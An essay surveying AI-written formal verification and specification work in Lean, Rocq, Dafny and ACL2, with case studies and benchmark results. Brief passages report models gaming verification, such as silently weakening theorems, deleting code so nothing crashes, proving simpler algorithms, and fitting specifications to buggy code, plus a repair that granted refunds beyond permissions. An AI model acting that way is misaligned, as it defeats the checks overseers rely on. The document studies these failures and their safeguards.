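Most of these experiments record only whether the whole proof succeeded. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for lemmas from the rest of the proof. The system receives a Lean program and its specification and works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model proposes a set of lemmas together with a proof that they imply the goal. Lean checks that proof, and a testing tool tries random inputs on each lemma. If any lemma is false, the system discards the whole proposal. It scores the surviving proposals by how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal, which it estimates by counting logical and program operators. One example is a function that finds the only element that occurs once in a list where all others occur twice. Its correctness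 theorem has 18 operators, and the model splits it into lemmas with 7 and 8. The system then repeats the process on the open goal with the most operators.

In the second stage, the model tries to prove each remaining lemma, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.

Splitting problems into lemmas made a large difference. On 189 introductory programming tasks, Gemini-3 Flash proved 19.6% when it had to write whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro split the problems first. A small model that Li and colleagues had trained to do both the splitting and the proving reached 68.8%, and over all three of their benchmarks it proved 62.0% of 427 tasks. The best of the other systems they tested proved 23.8%, though Li and colleagues did not give every system the same amount of computation.

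Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the model's proposals, depending on the benchmark, because the proof that the lemmas imply the goal failed. Random testing found a false lemma in 32% to 46% of runs. These mistakes wasted computing time but could not lead to a false theorem, and the same would be true in ACL2.

Together with the later scores, this is strong evidence that language models can find the lemmas for short programs. The successful proofs in Li and colleagues' study used an average of 8 to 17 lemmas, depending on the benchmark, while the K5 division proof needed about 1,200. Many of those 1,200 were routine facts about rounding, which a model could probably prove quickly, but they also had to work together as a library. The experiments start over with each problem, so they don't test whether a model can build such a library over months or repair it when the code changes.

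### How ACL2 might compare

Neither the vericoding benchmark nor AlgoVeri includes ACL2, so its place in the ranking is a matter of judgement.

ACL2's automation should make proofs easier for a model to write. After the two definitions, the list-reversal proof consisted of four theorem statements and no proof steps, because ACL2 chose the inductions and did the algebra. In Lean, the model would usually have to write more of these details itself. Dafny's high scores suggest that models benefit when the prover fills them in. ACL2s also produces counterexamples automatically, and the best version of Medley and Manolios's loop used them.

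ACL2's style of proof could make it harder for models to use. In Dafny or Lean, an author typically names a lemma at the point where the proof needs it. ACL2 applies its rewrite rules wherever they match, so a model might have the right mathematical idea but state it as a rule that makes the prover loop or that never applies. A model also has to learn which of the many subgoals ACL2 prints matter, which might be why the full output hurt more than it helped.

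The shortage of training text is harder to assess. ACL2's large libraries have given models some material to learn from, but recent work on training models to write proofs has focused on Lean. The mistakes with parentheses and `floor` are what one would expect from a model trained on too little ACL2, and they resemble Gemini-3 Flash's trouble with Verus. However, the prover reports such mistakes immediately, and a strong model with fifty attempts can make a few and still succeed.

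The best current models would probably do well on short programs in ACL2, though perhaps after more failed attempts than in Dafny. Rewrite rules are a more serious worry in large projects, where a badly phrased lemma can disrupt many later proofs. Researchers could test the prediction about short programs fairly easily by translating AlgoVeri's 77 specifications into ACL2 and running the same models on them.

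### What the tests leave out about specifications

All these experiments provide much less evidence about specification than about proof, because the model receives the statement it has to prove. In Medley and Manolios's work, the statement for every function is that it terminates. The measure is not part of the specification, since someone who calls the function only needs to know that it terminates.

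In the vericoding tasks, the specification exists before the model starts. Bursuc and colleagues added a description in ordinary language to one group of tasks, and it did not improve the results. That makes sense if the model only has to satisfy the formal statement, rather than work out what a user wants.

Models can score well even when the specifications are poor. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In Dafny, models met the weak specifications with trivial programs.

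AlgoVeri's careful specifications describe what an algorithm must return but not how it should work. The verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's Dafny solutions, but only 40.3% also passed another language model's check for cheating and for the wrong algorithm. In some cases Gemini had proved a simpler, slower algorithm than the one requested. Anyone who cares about speed would have to specify it or check it separately.

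Li and colleagues' tests also found counterexamples for 47 of their 427 tasks, where the program did not meet its specification. A counterexample shows that the program and specification are inconsistent, but someone who knows what the program is for has to decide which one is wrong.

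## Projects in which AI wrote the proofs, and what people still did

The controlled experiments used short, separate problems. Larger projects also require choosing definitions and organising many lemmas into one proof. Most of the evidence about how AI handles that work comes from people describing their own projects, very few of which used ACL2.

The best ACL2 example is an October 2025 trial by Mike Dodds, a formal-methods researcher who had never used the prover. Dodds (2025) spent about four hours with Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets Claude models edit files and run commands. He wrote only prompts, and Claude proved more than 50 theorems from *Software Foundations*, a textbook that teaches a different prover, Rocq (formerly called Coq). In that time Claude also built a server that keeps an ACL2 session open for an agent to use.

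The definitions and theorems came from the textbook. Claude translated them into ACL2 and found the lemmas and hints that the prover needed. Nobody had to build a formal model, because everything was in ACL2's own language.

One of the theorems is about multiplying the numbers in a list. If `prod` computes that product, then joining two lists multiplies their products:

```lisp
(equal (prod (append x y))
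       (* (prod x) (prod y)))
```

For (2 3) and (4 5), both sides are 120. The proof is by induction on x. Let a be the first element of x, r the product of the remaining elements, and q the product of y. The induction hypothesis turns the left side into a × (r × q), and the definition of `prod` turns the right side into (a × r) × q. The mathematics is very easy, but Claude had to switch rewrite rules off and on to complete the proof. A rule that rearranges the factors too early can leave an expression that the next rule no longer matches. Claude controlled the rules for a user who hadn't learned how to do it.

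The trial is weaker evidence about hard lemmas. *Software Foundations* is a standard textbook whose solutions are easy to find online, and ACL2's libraries already contain many similar facts about lists.

Another newcomer got less help from AI. *ACL2 in Dafny eyes* (2026) describes translating the solution to an exercise from Dafny into ACL2. When the newcomer looked for ACL2 counterparts to Dafny's data types, web searches and chats with language models did not always give satisfactory answers. Dodds's agent could run ACL2 and correct itself, which may explain much of the difference.

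No one appears to have published a case in which ACL2 checked AI-written production code. Kestrel Institute advertises this service, but the larger publicly described projects use other provers, mainly Rocq and Lean.

### A compiler proof with a human template

Zoe Paraskevopoulou helps to develop CertiRocq, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave like the originals. The compiler works in stages, and one of them gives a name to every intermediate result:

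```
f(g(x) + 1)     becomes     a = g(x)
                            b = a + 1
                            f(b)
```

Proving that this stage never changes what a program does is much harder than the example suggests, because the theorem covers every program in the source language. Paraskevopoulou had started the proof by hand but set it aside because the reasoning was complex and would take too long. In February 2026 she gave it to Claude Code. She recounts in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) that Claude wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours and that she wrote none of the proof code.

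In her first prompt, Paraskevopoulou told Claude to study the finished proof for a related stage of the compiler and use the same technique. Claude planned the new proof, wrote helper lemmas, ran Rocq, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for many hours without supervision. She told it which part to prove next. In a few places it got stuck, and she had to work out the reasoning herself and explain it in English.

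Paraskevopoulou reports in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* that the older proof took human experts several months. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's ability, because Claude had a proof technique to copy. In the terms used for the K5 proof, people supplied the program, the specification and the overall strategy, and Claude supplied nearly all the lemmas and did the steering.

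Paraskevopoulou then used a model to turn about 45 pages of handwritten proof about a language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) into 4,400 lines of Rocq. This took one weekend, and the model found a small, fixable error in the original. She also succeeded in extending the compiler proof to programs that never stop and to a richer source language, but she mentions frustration and limitations. For those extensions, she found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 considerably more effective than Claude.

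She also warns that models can silently weaken the theorem they are supposed to prove. If a model added only the condition that x has at most one element, any of these provers would accept the faulty version of `rev1`, so the model must not be able to change the theorem statement.

### Where the models got stuck

Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude on a larger proof, about the borrow checker of Move, another smart-contract language. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. A presentation by the developers of Lean (2026) reports that Sergey wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days, which would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. By that estimate, AI made the work four or five times faster.

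Claude repaired broken proofs, applied established patterns to new cases and handled the routine parts. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. Reasoning about function calls, for instance, took two days. The K5 proof also combined routine lemmas with a few that required insight.

Some projects needed even less human help with lemmas. Paraskevopoulou mentions that Tristan Hume had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 258 of the 260 lemmas in a proof about how long certain very small computing machines can run before they stop. In September 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". Sergey and Paraskevopoulou used models from a few months later. Anthropic has since released stronger ones, so the places where those models got stuck are a poor guide to what a model can't do now.

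A model may also need many attempts to succeed. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers parts of a widely used compression library written in C. Agents completed 22 theorems over 1,595 sessions, or about 72 sessions per theorem. That number would matter more if a person had to attend each session. The agents wrote the proofs and made revisions that people had approved, while people kept control of the formal models and specifications.

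### Anthropic and Theorem turn tests into specifications

The largest project so far avoided most of the specification work by reusing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents proofs that Anthropic and the start-up Theorem produced about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) independently describe the method and criticize it in detail.

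The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, short programs that pass a block of bytes to the library. A tool called a fuzzer runs each test repeatedly with different bytes, looking for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem that, for all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program finishes normally, with no memory errors and no failed checks.

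The process has several steps:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, the open processor design. For C and C++ code, it adds instructions that make the program crash when it misuses memory or does something the language leaves undefined. Without them, such an error could go unnoticed.
2. Software combines the program with Theorem's formal model of a RISC-V processor and of a Linux process, and generates the specification. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
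3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's small kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library. The software generates a new specification from the changed program, and Claude proves that one.

A program's behaviour depends partly on the operating system, which may refuse a request for more memory, for example. The theorem therefore covers every response the model of Linux allows and every arrangement of the program in memory.

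In the fourth step, Claude could cheat by deleting code from the library until nothing was left to crash. To discourage this, Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes to the code and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects. They also logged and audited every change.

The pipeline produced proofs for 239 tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction, and the total is about 180 million lines. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel has about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. The seL4 theorem is much stronger, since it covers what the kernel does as well as whether it crashes, and people wrote its proof with some care for length.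 But no team of people could have written 180 million lines of any quality. Generating so much text is expensive, and Lim and colleagues list token use (tokens are the units of text that a language model processes) among the things that have to come down.

Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. One in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs write past the end of a buffer. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

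The division of labour here was very different from that in the K5 proof. Open-source developers had already written the code and the tests, Theorem supplied a single model for all the libraries, a program generated the specifications, and Claude found the lemmas. The remaining human work went mostly into the shared model and the pipeline, so the human work per library falls as the number of libraries grows. The total effort was still substantial, and Anthropic's post has fifteen authors.

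### What the fuzz tests leave out

The specification required so little work partly because it is weak. Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, illustrate the problem with a small made-up library for reading a stream of bytes. In simplified form, its reading function is:

```
read(h, len):
    if h.pos ≥ h.size:  return 0
    if len > h.size:    len = h.size      # should be h.size − h.pos
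    copy len bytes, starting at h.pos
    h.pos = h.pos + len
```

Here `h.size` is the length of the stream and `h.pos` is how far the caller has read. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. On the first read `h.pos` is 0, so the mistake in the third line makes no difference, and the theorem that the test never crashes is true for every input. But reading a stream in pieces is also a normal way to use such a library. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40, the second read starts at byte 40 and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream.

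A fuzz test usually covers only part of what a library offers. In 29 of the libraries, Lim and colleagues found that an average of 22.1% of the functions available to other programs appear in the test. The figure was 58% for zlib, a compression library, and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. Judging by these percentages alone would probably overstate the danger left untested, because developers tend to aim fuzz tests at the functions that handle untrusted data. But a function that appears in a test can still have a bug that only a different sequence of calls would trigger, as `read` does.

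A theorem about every legal sequence of calls would also be harder to prove. The proof would need an invariant that holds between calls. For this library, the invariant is that `h.pos` never exceeds `h.size`. Each function has to preserve it, and the faulty `read` does not. In a real library, the invariant might have to describe linked structures in memory and specify which part of the program is responsible for each buffer. Lim and colleagues have written such broader tests for the 29 libraries and published them as a challenge, without proofs. Choosing fuzz tests therefore reduced both the specification work and the lemma work for Anthropic and Theorem, and their success doesn't show that Claude could prove the broader theorems at the same scale.

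The model covers only programs that run as a single thread and contain all their library code in one file. It also leaves out errors that arise when the hardware misbehaves. Most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor, compiled without the extra checks. A proof about the RISC-V program is good evidence about the source code, but anyone who relies on a different compiled version still has to trust the compiler that made it.

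A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family that most PCs and servers use. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 combined the strongest available language models with guidance from human experts, and they want the result to be a framework they can reuse for other programs.

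### Proofs of what a program should do

Two other parts of Anthropic's project went beyond showing that programs don't crash. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. The standard defines a short header, the compressed data and a checksum that reveals damage. This theorem is much stronger than one that only rules out crashes, because a decompressor that always returned an empty file would never crash but would not meet the standard. As with the IEEE standard at AMD, engineers had settled what the program should do long before anyone tried to prove that it did.

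In the other, AI wrote the program as well as the proof. The program is an interpreter, written in Rust, for part of the Python language, and the proof, in Verus, shows that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could itself be wrong, so the project also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences in the remaining 850 or so turned out to be known edge cases.

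Of these examples, the interpreter comes closest to checking AI-written code the way ordinary users would want. But this work had the unusual advantage that CPython already existed, so the project could test the formal description against a working program any number of times. Someone who asks an AI for a new billing system has no earlier version to compare it with.

zkSecurity describes a smaller project in which AI also does both jobs. Its agents write RISC-V assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions, and prove it correct in Lean. The code is for systems that produce cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, where a bug can be extremely hard to trace afterwards. The researcher took the idea from a paper published in 2013 and had wanted to try it for years, but writing the proofs by hand looked like too much work.

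In principle, ACL2 could support the same methods. Carl Kwan's model of the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions is a start, but proofs like Anthropic's would need a model of Linux and of the other instructions the programs use. ACL2's lack of a small kernel would also be a bigger worry with machine-written proofs of this size than it was at AMD.

### Reading what the machine wrote

As people write fewer proofs, they spend more of their time reading definitions and theorem statements. The cryptography company Succinct had Claude prove results from a research paper in Lean. The proofs needed little human involvement, but someone had to check that the Lean statements meant the same as the English ones. Claude built a page that shows the two side by side to help with this audit, which Succinct found much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Succinct warns in *An Experiment in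 Formal Verification with Claude* that a full cryptographic protocol can require an audit of a thousand lines.

The reader's job is harder when AI also writes the formal model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of one of Anthropic's software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, agree that the bugs were real but argue that such a run does not yet prove the code correct, because the theorems are about the AI's Lean version, which may misrepresent the code.

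The handwritten model of the K5 carried the same risk. AMD's later translator reduced it, and Anthropic and Theorem avoid it by starting from the compiled program. Having a language model rewrite the code in Lean is quicker to set up than either method but less reliable, so it is better suited to finding bugs than to proving there are none.

### Successes, failures and missing comparisons

A completed proof is strong evidence that AI can do a particular piece of work, even if the person reporting it picked a favourable example or has a product to sell, because anyone with the files can run the checker. But the choice of examples matters a great deal when estimating how often AI succeeds and how much it costs.

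Someone who fails to prove a theorem with Claude is less likely to write about it than someone who succeeds. The large Anthropic project has this problem too. Its 123 libraries are a small part of OSS-Fuzz, which covers more than a thousand projects, and its success rate depends on how many others the team tried and how it chose them. The results of the controlled experiments include failures, so their percentages are more informative, even though the programs are much shorter.

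The people involved also had unusual expertise. Paraskevopoulou could explain a step where the AI was stuck because she had spent years on the compiler and had already proved something similar. Sergey could supply a missing strategy for much the same reason. An ordinary programming team might have been stuck at the same places for weeks or failed to notice that a theorem had become weaker.

Estimates of the time saved depend on how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody measured. Sergey's five to six months is an expert's guess. Theorem makes a similar comparison for a demonstration in which AI translated 1,276 problems from Rocq to Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. According to VentureBeat, the company estimates that the same task would take people about 2.7 person-years. Theorem sells AI verification and Anthropic sells Claude, so both benefit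 from large estimates. Tolmach and Klaus have the opposite incentive, because their company sells the expertise in modelling and specification that they consider the new bottleneck.

The effort involved is also hard to compare, because Paraskevopoulou reports elapsed hours, Sergey reports working days, and the figure for the liblzma project is in agent sessions. Unlike Bishop Brock's record for the Motorola signal processor, none of these figures separates work on modelling from work on lemmas.

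Most of these projects are also too recent to show how well AI maintains proofs. Claude had to prove a new theorem each time it fixed a bug in one of the 123 libraries, and Paraskevopoulou's models extended a proof that was only weeks old, which is some evidence that AI can handle changes soon after the original work. AI might not need to repair old proofs if writing new ones becomes cheap enough, but at 600,000 lines for each test program, that depends heavily on the price of tokens.

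## Can machines write the specification, and who checks it?

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that returns the empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. In ACL2, with `orderedp` as the test for being in order, the program and its theorem are:

```lisp
(defun bad-sort (x)
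  (declare (ignore x))     ; the program never looks at its input
  nil)

(defthm bad-sort-is-ordered
  (orderedp (bad-sort x)))
```

ACL2 would prove this theorem immediately. To rule out the program, the specification must also require every number to occur as often in the output as in the input.

A specification is *weak* if it permits results that the user would reject, as the first version does. It is *wrong* if it requires something the user doesn't want, such as descending order when the user wanted ascending. It is *vacuous* if no input meets its precondition, because then every program satisfies it. For example, a precondition meant to allow only non-empty lists without repeats might say that the list is non-empty and that the numbers at positions i and j differ for all i and j. No list meets this precondition, because i and j can be the same position.

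The repaired specification fully determines the output when sorting plain numbers, but not when sorting records. A shop that sorts its orders by date may want orders from the same day to stay in the sequence they arrived in. The specification requires only that the output be in order and be a rearrangement of the input, so a program could still swap those orders, and only the shop knows whether that matters.

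No prover can detect this kind of fault. ACL2 receives only formulas, not the shop's wishes. Two shops could submit the same program and specification and get the same proof, though only one of them might have the program it wanted. If somebody wrote the missing wish as a formula, ACL2 could compare it with the specification, but someone would then have to check that the new formula matched the wish.

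Provers can find faults in a specification that don't depend on what the user wants. In *WybeCoder* (2026), language models could try to disprove a specification instead of writing a program for it, and they proved that no program could meet 12 of the specifications in VERINA, a Lean benchmark. A vacuous precondition is also detectable, but only if somebody tests for it. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct output in a test set and rejected every incorrect one, even though its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle.

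Weak specifications can get past experts too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" repaired the specification by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result.

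### How well models specify small functions

The most detailed evidence on machine-written specifications comes from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has a hand-written formal specification that is hidden from the model. The model gets only an English description and must write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the hidden one. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. In 2025 no system completed more than one problem.

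*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, better tools and more time. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote arguably valid specifications for 159 problems (98.8%), counting a problem as solved if any of three runs succeeded. Single runs over the whole set reached 91.3% and 97.5%.

Specifications for only 67 problems passed CLEVER's own scoring, mostly because the human-written specifications were faulty. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. For 13 more problems, the English description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the human-written specification, so no equivalence proof was possible.

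The 98.8% figure depends partly on Claude's own judgment of which specifications were valid. After Claude wrote a specification, a fresh copy of Claude tried to prove it equivalent to the human version. If it couldn't, it had to argue that the generated specification was at fault, that the human one was, or that both were defensible. Sosso and colleagues inspected these arguments and found them reliable, but nobody outside the project checked the generated specifications. A model that misreads a description when writing the specification could easily misread it again when judging.

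Of the 80 problems whose human specification was sound, Claude produced a provably equivalent specification for 65 (81.3%) and an arguably valid one for 78 (97.5%). Its real success rate on these problems is therefore probably between 81% and 98%.

On the 78 problems with sound specifications and no other defects, Claude proved a program correct in 89.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 92.3%. But Claude also completed proofs for 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or helper definition. It did so more often when the fault weakened the specification, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right.

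People made errors even though they worked carefully. Thakur and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing each other's, or about 107 hours for the whole set. Many of the faults were slips in logic, most commonly writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". If a specification says that the list is non-empty *and* the result is its largest element, no program can satisfy it for the empty list. Claude rarely made such mistakes, and its faulty specifications mostly left out a constraint.

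Ambiguous English was harder to handle. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the reasonable readings of 105 descriptions. It produced 290 specifications, but only 15, covering 11 problems, matched the human version. About half of the differences between defensible readings concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covers. Those inputs may have no right answer until somebody chooses one.

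All of these problems are small. They come from HumanEval, a well-known 2021 collection of Python exercises, and each requires a single function, such as one that checks whether a list reads the same in both directions and its numbers add up to at most w. The results are much weaker evidence about specifying a system in which many functions share data.

### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

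A language model that sees the program can base its specification on the program instead of on what the user asked for. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. The models received the problem description and one program, but weren't told whether the program was correct. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification, because the program doesn't do what the description requires.

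Some of the specifications still passed, because they were either too weak to expose the bug or described the buggy behaviour as correct. Wang and colleagues also had the model first work out the preconditions and postconditions from the description alone, but this did not fully solve the problem. An agent whose goal is to complete a proof has an added incentive to fit the specification to the code, which is another reason to keep the specification out of its control.

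Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, proposed an automatic test for weak specifications, which they call the equivalence score. Let P be the precondition, Q the postcondition and f the program. Ordinary verification proves only the first of these statements, and the score requires both:

```
P(x)               implies   Q(x, f(x))      the program meets the specification
P(x) and Q(x, y)   implies   y = f(x)        no other result would meet it
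```

Their example is a program that returns the larger of a and b, with a specification that requires only that the result be at least a. The first statement is true, but the second is false because the specification also allows 7 when a = 1 and b = 2. The sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order fails in the same way.

Many existing specifications fail this test. In three earlier collections of verified Dafny programs, between 43% and 76% of the examples passed. A failure can also mean that Dafny didn't find a proof, but some of the examples were flawed. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 that experts had written. Their review and an earlier one found 14 with an error or ambiguity in the specification or the code, and Zeng and colleagues could repair only eight of these.

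The score rejects good specifications that deliberately allow several answers, such as "find any shortest route". It also accepts specifications that merely restate the program, bugs included. When Zeng and colleagues tested three commercial models on new problems, GPT-5 did best, producing matching code and specifications for 2.65% of them, but those solutions often solved a simpler problem than the one requested. These models are more than a year old, so the percentage is a poor guide to current ability. But the score would accept a restated program whichever model wrote it, so Zeng and colleagues add a second step that translates the specification back into English for the user to check.

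### A restaurant's payment system

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) moves from exercises to software that handles real card payments at Dubray's own restaurant. Claude models wrote the program, which must keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company's records in agreement, even when messages get lost or a customer taps a card just as someone cancels the sale.

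Seven language models read the code and wrote formal descriptions of how it moves from one state to the next. Dubray scored each description by replaying 101 recorded steps. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got every step right when they could write a plain function from the old state to the new one. The required format affected the scores more than the language did. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 95.8% with a plain function and zero when it had to follow a particular software library's conventions.

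These scores measure how faithfully a model describes what the program does, which is formal modelling, and not whether it can specify what the program should do. For the specification, Dubray extracted a short list of properties from the code's comments and safeguards. They included that the system never loses a charge, never charges twice and never charges for a sale it reports as cancelled. A model checker then searched for ways to violate these properties.

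The study found seven gaps. In the most serious one, an employee cancels a sale while the payment request is still on its way to the terminal. The terminal has nothing to cancel yet. The request then arrives, and the customer can still tap a card. The payment company takes the money while the register shows the sale as cancelled.

Dubray had tested the code against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's system. A single experiment with the company's real test server showed that one reply had a different format from the emulator's. The code expected the emulator's format, so a set of recovery steps could never run. The code and the emulator came from the same author and the same family of models. Both contained the same mistake, and a specification derived from either would have contained it too.

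The first repair also issued refunds automatically, until Dubray pointed out that the register has no refund permissions for individual employees. The change would in effect have let every employee issue refunds. Neither the code nor the formal model contained this rule.

Dubray owns the restaurant, designed the programming pattern that the software uses, and relied on Claude models to audit code that Claude models had written. These limitations are serious for the comparison between formats but matter less for the payment gaps, three of which Dubray reproduced by running the unmodified program against the emulator.

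### Is knowing what to specify the real bottleneck?

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the central bottleneck is validating specifications, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, the correct output for (1 2 3 2 4) could be (1 2 3 4), which keeps one copy of each number, or (1 3 4), which drops every number that repeats. Either reading can be specified precisely, and a program can be proved to meet it.

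Chechik, Kang and colleagues similarly write in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, that researchers understand little about how to check a specification against a user's intent. One of the seminar's working groups concluded that people remain essential for understanding specifications and choosing between alternatives, and warned of bias when the same AI model writes both the code and the specification. Pamela Zave of Princeton reported that 62% of the code in her formal model of network architecture exists only to validate it, which suggests how much work thorough checking can take.

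Computer scientist Martin Kleppmann is more optimistic. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. The seL4 proof, for instance, took about half a person-day per line of C. He also expects AI to translate between formal specifications and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing details in translation manageable.

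The two positions are largely compatible, because specification can become the bottleneck without taking more time than before. Kleppmann compares specification with the effort that proof used to require, and is right that specification was usually the smaller task. Lahiri asks what will be hard once proof takes little effort, and Kleppmann agrees that the challenge will then move to the specification.

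They differ more on how well people and AI will handle the remaining work. CLEVER supports Kleppmann on the effort of writing specifications, since 40 minutes per function is very little by the standards of formal verification. It gives less support to the idea that the risks are manageable, because half of the specifications were faulty even after a second person had reviewed them. But AI agents found those faults, so AI can help check specifications as well as write them.

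How much specification work remains also depends on the kind of program. In three situations, most of it is already done.

**General properties.** A tool can generate the specification when the property is one almost everyone wants, such as that a program doesn't crash or read memory it shouldn't, as in Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about open-source libraries. Tools can also write many of the annotations such proofs need. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system whose machine-written annotations let a verifier prove 604 of 811 properties of real C projects and competition programs. For the competition programs, the annotations were mainly loop invariants, which are lemmas rather than statements of what people want the program to do.

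**Reference implementations.** If a slow but trusted program exists, the specification can be that the new program gives the same results. The list-reversal proof worked this way, with `rev` as the specification. The old program's decisions about what the program should do, including any mistakes, then become part of the specification.

Published standards also define much of what a program should do, as the IEEE standard did for AMD. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which uses language models to translate internet standards into specifications in a specialised language. Other tools then generate verified code that reads the data, and the method has worked for 20 network formats. Somebody still has to check the translation from prose, but they can compare it with a standard that many engineers have already read and tested.

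A specification taken from a standard may be long. Thakur and colleagues left one HumanEval problem out of CLEVER because the program had to return an MD5 checksum, a number computed from a file by a fixed series of operations. The only way to specify the result is to describe those operations, so the specification is nearly the same as the program.

Lahiri's argument applies most strongly to new software for a particular organisation. Even there, some properties carry over between projects. Any shop would want a payment system that never charges twice, but the rule about refunds was specific to Dubray's restaurant.

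### Checking a specification in ACL2

ACL2 can check a specification in three ways before anyone has written the program. The first is to run it on examples. This specification of sorting takes an input x and a proposed output y, and `perm` tests whether one list is a rearrangement of the other:

```lisp
(defun sort-spec (x y)
  (and (orderedp y)
       (perm y x)))
```

Because `sort-spec` is an ordinary function, a user can try it on outputs that should pass and outputs that shouldn't. For the input (3 1 3), three versions of the specification give these results:

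| Proposed output | In order | In order, with the same values | In order, and a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 3 3) | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| (1 3) | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| (3 1 3) | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The third row shows that "the same values" is still too weak, because it lets the program drop a repeated number. Lahiri recommends this kind of test, deliberately altering outputs to see whether the specification rejects them. Many Dafny specifications use quantifiers ("for all" or "for some" values) and won't run directly, so Lahiri had to develop special techniques to evaluate them. ACL2 specifications with quantifiers have the same problem, but ACL2 users often write recursive tests like `orderedp` instead.

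The second method is ACL2s's search for counterexamples. *Integrating Testing and Interactive Theorem Proving* (2011) reports that students often struggle to write specifications and that the search helps them find their mistakes. It can also help experts. When an experienced user who applied ACL2 to industrial designs asked the ACL2 mailing list for help proving a conjecture, ACL2s immediately found values for which the conjecture as stated was false. In *Using ACL2 To Teach Students About Software Testing* (2022), Gamboa and Thoney had students investigate checksum algorithms with the same tool, and stating the properties correctly was a large part of the exercise.

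A search for inputs on which the program violates its specification won't reveal that the specification is weak, because a bad program may satisfy it. To find a weakness, the user can ask ACL2s to refute the claim that the specification allows only one output:

```lisp
(implies (and (integer-listp x) (integer-listp y) (integer-listp z)
              (sort-spec x y)
              (sort-spec x z))
         (equal y z))
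```

If `sort-spec` required only order, ACL2s could return the counterexample x = (2 1), y = () and z = (1 2), showing that the specification allows both the empty list and the sorted one. With the full specification, the claim is true, and ACL2 can prove it with suitable lemmas. This check is the second half of Zeng and colleagues' equivalence score, but it doesn't need a program.

A similar trick detects vacuous specifications. The user tries to prove that no input meets the precondition. A proof means the specification is vacuous, and a counterexample is an input that the specification covers.

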